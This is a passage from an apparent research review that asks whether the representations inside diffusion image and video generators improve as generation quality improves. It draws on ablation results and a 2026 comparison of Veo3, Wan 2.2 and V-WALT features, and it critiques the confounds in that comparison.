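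The result suggests that features and generation are related, at least in one direction. It also suggests that the diffusion loss alone is a slow way to learn such features, since otherwise the extra term would help little. In the table from Chen, Liu and colleagues, removing the tokenizer's perceptual loss, which compares images using a network trained to classify them, made both the features and the generated images worse. In both studies, information from a recognition model helped with both tasks. Neither result shows that lowering the diffusion loss by other means, such as a larger model, would improve the features.

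### Larger video generators

The most recent evidence that features improve as generation improves comes from video. Earlier studies found that the features of video diffusion models were good for judging depth and camera position but poor for recognising what was happening. *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is no longer true of the best generators. It compares Google's Veo3 and the openly available Wan 2.2 with V-WALT, an older model from the earlier studies.

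For their main comparison, which doesn't require training a probe, they took 1,024 captioned videos and found each video's ten nearest neighbours according to the diffusion model's features. They then found the ten nearest neighbours of its caption according to a language model, and counted how many the two lists shared. If a video of a dog catching a ball has other dog videos as neighbours in both lists, the features reflect what the caption describes. Veo3 had the most overlap, followed by Wan 2.2 and then V-WALT.

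For both newer models, the overlap was largest at a noise level of 60%. In Veo3, a linear probe for recognising actions also worked best at about 60% noise, roughly 70% of the way through the network. A probe that could weight parts of the video differently worked best with less noise, about 30%, and slightly later in the network. King and colleagues think that fine details survive at lower noise but are scattered across the video, so a simple average loses them.

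The paper concludes that stronger generators have richer features. This may be right, but the main text doesn't give the three models' losses, which wouldn't be comparable anyway because each model has its own compression network. The models also differ in training data and architecture. Better data or more parameters could explain all the evidence from this comparison, without any separate effect of loss. Comparing checkpoints from the training of a single video model would avoid these differences and show whether its features improve as its loss falls.

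The training captions may also have taught the models to organise videos the way captions do. King and colleagues used a generic description when reading the features, so the models couldn't copy the answer from the prompt, but training had already taught them to generate videos from detailed captions.

Veo3's features were also much better for some tasks than for others. On a dataset of short actions, such as pouring something or only pretending to, they gave 72.6% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for V-WALT and 72.2% for a leading model designed for understanding video. For captioning photographs, they scored 54.9 on a standard measure of agreement with human captions, while features from a model trained to match images with text scored 118.5. Higher resolution and training on several noise levels raised Veo3's score to 102.0 without changing the generator or its loss.
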